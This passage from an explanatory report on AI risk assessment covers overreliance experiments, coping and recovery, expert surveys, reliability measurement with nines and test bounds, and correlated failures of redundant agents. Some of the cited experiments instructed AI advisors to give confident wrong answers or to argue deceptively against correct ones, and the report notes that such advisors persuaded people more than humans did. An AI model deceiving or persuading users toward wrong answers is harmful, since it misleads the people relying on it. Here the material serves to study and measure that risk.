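### How often people accept wrong answers

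The simplest way to measure reliance on AI is to count how often people's final answers match the AI's. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore record each person's own answer first and count how often people switch to the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, and reported right and wrong advice separately. The rate for wrong advice is the relevant one for estimating vulnerability.

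Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others, at random. Their results give at least four candidates for the probability of harm:

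| Measure, for puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, among people who consulted the chatbot | 79.8% |
| Wrong advice accepted, among everyone who could consult it | about 42% |
| Wrong final answers, whatever the cause | 68.5% |
| Increase in wrong answers compared with people working alone | 14.3 percentage points |

The right figure depends on how the analyst counts exposure. It is 79.8% if N is the number of times people ask the chatbot for help, and 42% if N is the number of puzzles people face with a chatbot available. The second figure is lower because people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. To estimate uplift, the analyst needs the 14.3 points, since people working alone also got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong.

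The same experiment shows why a high acceptance rate doesn't make a chatbot harmful overall. People got 71.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. With the chatbot wrong half the time, that averages 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. However, their confidence rose by more than their accuracy did.

An interface that helps people reject wrong advice can also lead them to reject right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces for an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. With one version, people rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice but accepted only 67.8% of the right advice. With another, they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and accepted 77.4% of the right advice. Assuming that people who rejected wrong advice always made the right decision, they were right about 62% of the time with the first version and 67%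 with the second. The second version therefore gave better results overall, even though it left people more vulnerable to the AI's errors. The first would be better if following wrong advice did much more harm than ignoring right advice.

### Trust and feedback

A system's past performance affects how readily people accept its next mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by telling an AI advisor which answer to argue for. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. The advisor was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%.

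| Students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation | Advisor previously right | Advisor previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad advisor, but they also became more likely to accept a rare mistake by the good one. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no clear difference, as chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%. The experiment measured an effect similar to the one in the hypothetical refund example, where staff checked a more accurate agent less carefully. A rise in acceptance of errors from 21% to 67% would cancel a two-thirds cut in the error rate. The experiment compared perfect and useless advisors, so a realistic improvement would probably change acceptance by less.

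The advisor was also trying to persuade people and was allowed to lie, which is not true of most chatbot errors. Among students who were simply shown the supposed correct answer, 17% gave up their own, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An ordinary wrong answer with a plausible explanation probably has an effect between these two. In another experiment, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Replacing a human advisor with an equally accurate AI could therefore increase the harm from each error.

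Another protection is to admit ignorance and look for help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, using questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, 44% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no AI, compared with 3% when they could consult it. In another, the share fell from 35% to 1% when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped only a little.

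Money and feedback together had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. People who earned a bonus for correct answers and learned at once whether they were right rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, up from 20.0%, but still followed more than half of it. Wharton's account of the research, *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), suggests that chatbots should flag uncertainty and prompt users to check an answer before accepting it. The shop could try this by having its agent mark doubtful refunds, but it would need to measure whether staff then caught more errors or just worked more slowly.

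All these participants were solving problems in an experiment and had little to lose. Evidence from medicine is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

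By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't show how often they catch a wrong one, because notes that are similar overall could still contain a few accepted errors. The refund shop can't use any of these percentages in place of tracing its own agent's errors.

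### Detecting and undoing the damage

Harm also depends on how much of the damage people detect and repair after a mistake gets through. Suppose customers or accountants later spot 80% of the payments that staff missed, and the bank can return 75% of those. The shop then recovers 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the money. Its average loss per missed payment falls from $120 to $48, and its monthly loss falls from $3,600 to $1,440.

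Some failures keep doing harm until someone stops them. If a fault sends $400 an hour to the wrong accounts, and staff take two hours to notice it and one to shut the agent down, the shop loses $1,200. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, the shop loses at least $24,000. The shop should therefore record how long each incident lasted, and not only the median, because one weekend incident could cause most of the year's losses while the median stayed at three hours.

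Backups limit the loss when an agent deletes or corrupts data. With a daily backup, an accident at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours' work. But suppose the backup fails to restore 5% of the time, and rebuilding the records would then take 5,000 hours. The average loss is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 5,000, or about 261 hours, nearly all of it from failed restorations. Testing whether the backup works therefore matters far more here than making backups every hour. The agent must not have permission to delete the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the data and the backups.

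Restoring a backup can't undo some harms. If the agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop can delete the message but can't make the recipient forget the address. Quick detection may still help, because the shop can warn the customer.

### Differences between groups

An average can hide large differences between the people an event reaches. Losing $120 for a week may not matter to one customer but may cause another to miss a rent payment. In the radiology study, experience greatly reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to reject it.

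People who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more often, so exposure and vulnerability rose together. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask it 10 questions a week and accept 40% of its errors, while the other half ask 30 and accept 80%. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong, 1,000 users accept 140 errors a week. Using the averages of 20 questions and 60% acceptance would give only 120.

Vulnerability can also come from people's circumstances. For software that predicts reoffending, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* lists ethnicity, economic conditions and education among attributes that may make people susceptible to harm. For instance, a defendant who can't afford a lawyer may be less able to challenge a wrong score. An assessor should report the loss for such groups separately, as with the older people and autistic children who use social robots, because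 each group may be too small to affect the average.

### The ratings of 272 experts

Measurements like these cover particular tasks, while the broadest evidence for society as a whole is the expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

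| Group or sector | Typical median rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Public, consumers and workers affected by AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| AI developers | 3–4 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 for most risks |
| Information sector | 4–5 for disinformation and loss of privacy |
| National security | 4–5 for dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
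| Health care | 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance |
| Hotels and food, farming and manufacturing, arts | 2–3 |

Finance also ranked among the most vulnerable sectors, especially to fraud and security failures. Experts agreed most at the top of the scale, reaching the survey's standard of consensus on 81% of group ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3.

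These ratings are ordinal, and the experts did not rate a cyberattack or privacy breach of a fixed size, so the ratings are not damage estimates. A flood analyst, by comparison, would fix the depth of the water before estimating damage. The survey's definition of vulnerability also combined exposure (how far a group uses or depends on AI) with sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if the hazard occurred). A hospital that barely uses AI but would suffer badly from a failure could therefore get the same rating as a hotel chain that uses AI everywhere but would suffer little. Only sensitivity is close to vulnerability in the risk equation, so multiplying the rating by the amount of use would count exposure twice.

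The sample is biased. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The ratings are most useful for deciding where to collect real data first. According to the study, disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it.

### Adapting society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. It argues that controlling developers will become harder as training costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and within two years the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers will also release models without safeguards, and users who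 have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

Their framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, if criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or put false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). Avoidance reduces the number of attacks, so it lowers the hazard or the exposure in the risk equation. Only defence and remedy reduce vulnerability, defence by lowering the probability that an attack does harm and remedy by lowering the loss when it does.

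The same approach applies to larger threats. For attacks on power or water systems, Bernardi and colleagues suggest stronger cyber defences, spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation. For election manipulation, they suggest tools that detect AI-generated content and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. They call society's capacity to make such adjustments its resilience. They offer these measures as illustrations and do not estimate how much harm each would prevent.

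They see adaptation as attractive partly because it would allow developers to release more models openly. Those releases could also undo some or all of the benefit. If better defences halve the harm from each attack but encourage releases that double the number of attacks, the total harm stays the same.

The Delphi experts judged users and the public most vulnerable but gave them little responsibility for reducing the risks, assigning most of it to general-purpose AI developers and governments. One expert warned that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". This criticism could apply to staff training and public awareness campaigns, but not to spare generators and compensation funds that someone other than the affected people pays for.

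### Dividing by the ability to cope

To calculate with the ability-to-cope divisor of Hendrycks and Mazeika, an analyst needs a scale for coping. Let c be the share of a loss that people recover. Then

remaining loss = L × (1 − c).

In the refund example, c is 0.6 and $48 of each $120 remains. Dividing by an ability to cope, A, gives the same answer if

A = 1 / (1 − c),

which is 2.5 here. On this scale, A is 1 when people recover nothing, and it rises without limit as recovery becomes complete. It never reaches zero, so a permanent loss is simply L.

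Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale instead falls to zero when recovery is impossible, so the ratio is undefined there. The "limitlessly great" risk they see in a permanent catastrophe comes from starting the scale at 0 rather than 1. If the bank can't return a wrong payment of $120, the shop's permanent loss is still only $120.

Human extinction is different because it destroys everything that would have come afterwards. This is a good reason to make L enormous, but it doesn't require a divisor. The tenfold cuts in probability that the paper values show the importance of that lost future better than a divisor does. Suppose a permanent catastrophe has the same small chance λ of happening each year. Civilisation then lasts 1/λ years on average. Cutting the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the average from 1,000 years to 10,000, and another tenfold cut raises it to 100,000. Each cut therefore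 adds more years than the last. These are finite numbers, so an analyst can use them to compare two dangers or two safeguards.

The size of a loss in a single year doesn't show whether people can recover from it. A town can rebuild after a flood and use what it learned to prepare for the next one, but nobody can correct the mistake after a permanent catastrophe. If such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Releasing a system in stages and fixing what goes wrong works only if people can survive the early failures.

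Some people may use "infinite" to mean that no benefit could justify the risk. Taken literally, that would rule out any action with any chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, even if it made a more likely catastrophe less probable. They could express the same concern as an upper limit on the yearly probability of permanent catastrophe, which would give developers a number to meet.

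## Measuring reliability: nines, repeated use and proof by testing

A limit on how often a system may fail is useful only if someone can check whether the system meets it. Engineers check this by measuring reliability, the probability that a system does what it should under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of demands. Percentages are a poor scale for very reliable systems because they make large differences in failure rate look small. A system that works 99% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that works 99.99% of the time.

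Engineers therefore count nines. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The refund agent handles 99.8% of requests correctly, or 2.7 nines. Engineers have long used nines to measure the availability of a service or the purity of a material. In his blog post *Nines of Safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed also using them to measure the chance of avoiding any highly undesirable outcome, such as a death or an accident.

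*Nines of Reliability*, a set of study questions on AI safety, compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% reliability adds 0.012 nines and going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, so the worked answer calls the second improvement about 25 times as meaningful. Whether it is depends on the consequences of failure. Both improvements prevent one failure in every hundred uses, so if each failure costs $120, they save the same amount. The second is worth far more when there is no recovery from a single failure, because it raises the system's average life from 50 uses to 100, while the first raises it only from 2.6 to 2.7.

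Nines also let us add instead of multiplying failure probabilities. If staff catch 70% of the refund agent's errors on every type of request, they add −log₁₀(0.3), or 0.5 nines, which brings the share of requests that end without an uncaught error to 3.2 nines. If staff do worst on the requests where the agent errs most, as in the costly case described earlier, that share is only 3.0 nines.

### How repeated use erodes reliability

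Suppose a system fails with probability q on each use, independently of the other uses. It gets through N uses without a failure with probability (1 − q)^N. When N × q is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to N × q, so the number of nines over all N uses is about

−log₁₀(N × q) = k − log₁₀ N.

Five nines per use therefore become about two nines over 1,000 uses.

| Nines per use | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses |
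|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The same rule applies to longer periods, larger groups and tasks with more steps. Reliability over a year is 2.6 nines lower than over a day, because a year has 365 days. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 50-step task without an error 95% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time.

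The shortcut stops working when failure becomes likely. The refund agent has 2.7 nines of reliability per request and handles about 1,700 requests a day. Subtracting 3.2 nines for that many requests leaves −0.5. Tao takes a negative result to mean that failure is very likely, and the exact chance of at least one wrong payment in a day is 97%.

Tao warns that the rule also assumes failures are independent. He imagines a workforce in which 99% of workers are trained and never fail at a task, while the other 1% are untrained and always fail. A worker picked at random has two nines of reliability on one task. If that worker repeats the task 1,000 times, the rule predicts that at least one failure is almost certain, but the reliability is still two nines because the same 1% of workers fail every time.

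Software can behave like this workforce. If the refund agent made all of its errors on the 1 customer in 500 whose name it misreads, a customer who made ten requests would still have a 0.2% chance of any error, but those affected would have errors on all ten. The shop's expected loss would be the same as before, because the expected number of errors is the number of uses multiplied by the error rate, whether or not the errors are independent. Independence does affect the chance of getting through a period with no errors.

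### What a failure-free test shows

If the true failure rate is q, a test of n independent trials has no failures with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test one time in twenty:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that its agent errs on fewer than 1 request in 500, the shop needs about 1,500 requests without an error. Each extra nine takes ten times as many trials, so showing five nines takes 300,000 trials. If one request fails, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the shop needs about 2,400 requests.

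*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a 95% bound means only that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. A system that barely meets the limit will also usually fail the test. An agent that errs on exactly 1 request in 500 has a 5% chance of handling 1,500 requests without an error, and one that errs a tenth as often still has only a 74% chance. Developers who want to prove reliability this way therefore need a system whose failure rate is well below the limit.

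Nobody can run such a test for the strictest limits. Testing against aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 34 years, provided the software never changed. He and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the "curse of rarity", meaning that when failures are very rare, most of the data contain little information about them. They think a self-driving car cannot be proved safe in every possible scenario. They propose proving that the overall failure rate is below a stated threshold, and then continuing to lower the threshold.

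The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on reading the official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, which would put its failure rate below 3.3%. But those runs covered only nine substances, ten times each. If the model handles a given page the same way every time, there were only nine independent trials, and the bound is 28%. The upper end of the researchers' own Bayesian estimate similarly rose from 3.6% to 33.5% when they counted substances instead of runs. A developer who wants to establish a low failure rate should therefore add new cases before repeating old ones.

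### Adding earlier evidence

Assessors can shorten a test by using earlier evidence. Bayesian inference does this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. Most assessors don't know enough to specify the whole distribution, so they guess part of it. When a test produces few failures or none, the updated estimate depends heavily on that guess. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that such extra assumptions "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

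*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative, which needs only a partial prior. In its example, an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the reliability claim.

Suppose the shop has confidence θ that its agent's error rate is at most ε, and it wants to claim that the rate is at most a larger number, b. In the worst case, a good agent has an error rate of exactly ε, and a bad one has a rate just above b, where it is most likely to survive the test. After n requests without an error, the shop's confidence in its claim is

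θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For a claim of at most 1 error in 500, the number of clean requests needed depends on the prior like this:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 5,000 | Clean requests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 500 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,850 |
| 50% | 1,630 |
| 80% | 865 |
| 90% | 415 |

The test without a prior needed 1,500, so a strong prior shortens the test by almost three quarters, while a weak one lengthens it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible level.

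But the prior needs its own justification. At 95% prior confidence, the shop would not need to run the test, and at 90% most of its final confidence still comes from what it believed beforehand. The strength of the prior also depends on the gap between ε and b. If the shop were 90% confident only that the rate was at most 1 in 500, no number of clean requests would raise its confidence above 90%, because in the worst case a bad agent would be almost indistinguishable from a good one.

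Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, review ways to justify a prior, such as experience with similar systems or the record of an earlier version, assuming the new version is an improvement. This assumption is hard to defend for a language model, since an update can raise its average accuracy but make it worse at some kinds of request. They also cite research that used conservative inference to identify cases where road testing could not feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability.

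Salako and Muhammad show that coarse failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car decides whether to let a manoeuvre go ahead or to intervene. Over 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangerous manoeuvres. A log that recorded only "four failures" would leave the assessor unsure how many of them were missed dangerous manoeuvres. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where the assessor doubts that one mile of driving is independent of the next.

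Conservative inference also supports releasing a system in stages, called "confidence bootstrapping", because a short period of use needs less evidence than a long one. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the next 100 uses have a 97% chance of producing no failures, compared with 74% for the next 1,000. If the 100 uses produce no failures, they add to the evidence for a longer stage.

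### Twelve measures for AI agents

Reliability in the strict sense requires a definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these is well defined for general-purpose agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. The paper therefore measures several kinds of behaviour that safety engineers care about, and calls this a working approach rather than a new definition of reliability.

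| Dimension | Measures | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | calibration, discrimination, Brier score | the agent's stated confidence and its results |
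| Safety | compliance, harm severity | the agent's actions and a list of constraints |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single measure.

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and calculate the share of runs that succeed, p̂. The score is

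(1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, but only 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three runs out of five. The score can distinguish between two agents that both have 60% accuracy. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, so its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't tell which requests to check.

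Five runs per task is a small number for this measure. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. The score also hardly distinguishes two nines of reliability from five, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time already scores at least 0.96.

The safety score follows the familiar risk calculation:

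safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

The safety score counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too, since a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one.

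The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer service requests, including refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made tools fail at random.

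Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording, so a customer who rephrased a request might get a different result. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

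Recent models did improve on some measures. Their stated confidence matched their results better, and they broke fewer rules. They also got better at telling likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. High-severity violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is the refund agent's main hazard.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used two benchmarks, one agent framework for each, and a language model to judge safety, and other researchers might choose different measures. They also set the models' randomness as low as they could, which may make agents look more reliable than in normal use. The study did not cover deliberate attacks or later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The τ-bench sample was also small. Even an agent that never failed would have passed only 26 different tasks, which is enough to put its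 failure rate below 11%, or about one nine.

The paper argues for measuring reliability separately from capability, because current models are far from error-free and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. It accepts that separate measurement would be unnecessary for a model that never made mistakes. It also accepts that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be of little use.

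### When redundant layers fail together

An owner who can't make one agent reliable enough can add a second to check it. If the two fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail with probability q₁ × q₂, so their nines can be added together. Two such refund agents with 2.7 nines each would have 5.4 together, and both would fail on the same refund once every five months, compared with 100 errors a month for one agent.

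A small shared weakness spoils this. Engineers often model it with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that have a common cause and so defeat both layers at once. For two refund agents that each err on 1 request in 500, the effect is:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Requests a month on which both err | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.7 |
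| 50% | 50 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 2.7 |

At 10%, the common cause accounts for nearly all the remaining errors, and making the rest rarer would hardly help.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often failures overlapped in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. With the same overlap, a second refund agent would catch only about 5 of the first one's 100 monthly errors.

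Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, because the second agent has to work with what the first one gives it. But using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, so sharing a model does contribute. Choosing that different model from another company made no clear further difference. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a buyer can't assume that a second supplier's model will make independent errors. It is safer to measure how often the two models fail on the same requests.

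Voting among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

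For averages of numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than 1.7.

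Voting does help when errors are random. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers from one model raised its accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Outcome consistency helps to show whether an agent's errors are random or recur on the same tasks. If each run has an independent 60% chance of success on every task, the majority of five runs is right 68% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

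The rule that combines the answers can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read each chemical's page and kept the hazard statements that a majority reported. If v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and m is the chance that the models outvote the truth, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m.

This can't fall below v, however good the models are. The vote failed only once, making it much more reliable than the weakest model, which failed on 30 of 90 runs, but not clearly better than the best, GPT-5-mini, which never failed. If the voting step had failed 5% of the time, the vote would have lost most of its advantage over the middle model. The voted answers did slightly better than the researchers had predicted by assuming that the models fail independently. Three different models therefore don't inevitably share failures, though nine chemicals are too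 few to settle the matter.

Dependence has the opposite effect on a chain in which every stage must work. Take four stages that each succeed 75% of the time. If they fail independently, the chain succeeds 32% of the time. If they always fail together, it succeeds 75% of the time. If no two ever fail together, one stage fails every time and the chain never succeeds. All three results are possible with the same separate success rates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum from records of how often stages succeed together. In one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to the ten they already had raised the minimum from 25% to 41%.

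An extra layer can also introduce a new hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, in which a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. The paper ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and recommends removing hazards instead, for example by replacing a dangerous material. For the refund agent, a payment tool that blocks a second payment for the same order would prevent double payments more reliably than a second agent checking for them.

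### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties. A system is reliable if it meets its specified requirements and safe if it causes no accidents. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the book to AI and draws the lesson that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

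Her main example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked as designed. More reliable legs or software would not have saved it, because the fault was in how the designers had combined them.

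A system can also be safe without being reliable. A fail-safe machine that often breaks down may never hurt anyone. Human operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that doesn't fit the situation. A refund agent that sent every request to a person would fail at its job but make no wrong payments.

Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. A self-driving car that stops whenever its confidence is low completes fewer trips than one that carries on, but at lower risk.

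A wider definition of failure, like the one in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, narrows the gap, because an agent that pays refunds correctly but leaks addresses then counts as unreliable. But somebody has to think of each requirement in advance, which nobody did for the lander's legs. Dobbe adds that a system with accurate components can still be unfair. A crime-prediction model may pass every technical test of bias and still lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods the police already patrol too heavily, because of how officers use it.

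In the risk equation, reliability per use measures the hazard rate for whatever failures somebody has defined. Reliability over N uses also accounts for the amount of use. Neither covers who a failure can reach, how much it harms them or whether they can recover. Suppose the shop replaces its agent with one that has 3.7 nines and makes 10 wrong payments a month instead of 100. The shop then trusts the new agent enough to stop checking payments and let it handle bulk orders. If the average wrong payment is now $1,500 and nobody catches any of them, the shop loses $15,000 a month, more than four times the $3,600 it lost before.

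## Combining the factors into a full risk model

The shop in the last example lost more money after buying a better agent, because the purchase also changed what its staff checked and which orders the agent handled. A single value for each factor can't represent these effects, so a risk model sets out the causal paths from a hazard to harm and assigns probabilities and amounts of harm to them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* divides this work into building scenarios and estimating them. It cites a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

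### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers often draw these paths as trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the shop's top event is a wrong refund that its staff don't notice. The agent misreads 0.15% of requests, and fraudsters deceive it in 0.05%. Either is enough to cause a wrong refund, so an OR gate joins them:

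1 − (1 − 0.0015) × (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.002.

Staff must also miss the error, which they do 30% of the time, so an AND gate multiplies the result by 0.3. The top event therefore happens in 0.06% of requests, or 30 times a month.

The risk equation gave the same 30, but the tree also helps the shop decide where to intervene. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the top event. In this tree, one is a misread request with a missed check, and the other is a deception with a missed check. Better staff checks would make both less likely, while an agent that read requests more accurately would make only the first less likely.

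An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The shop's event tree can start from the 30 unnoticed refunds. As in the earlier example, customers or accountants later spot 80% of them, and the bank returns 75% of those. The shop gets 18 refunds back and loses 12, including 6 that nobody spots and 6 that somebody spots but the bank can't return. At $120 each, those 12 cost the shop $1,440 a month. A fault tree and an event tree joined at the same event form what engineers call a bow-tie. Here the fault tree covers the hazard and the staff check, and the event tree covers the ability to cope.

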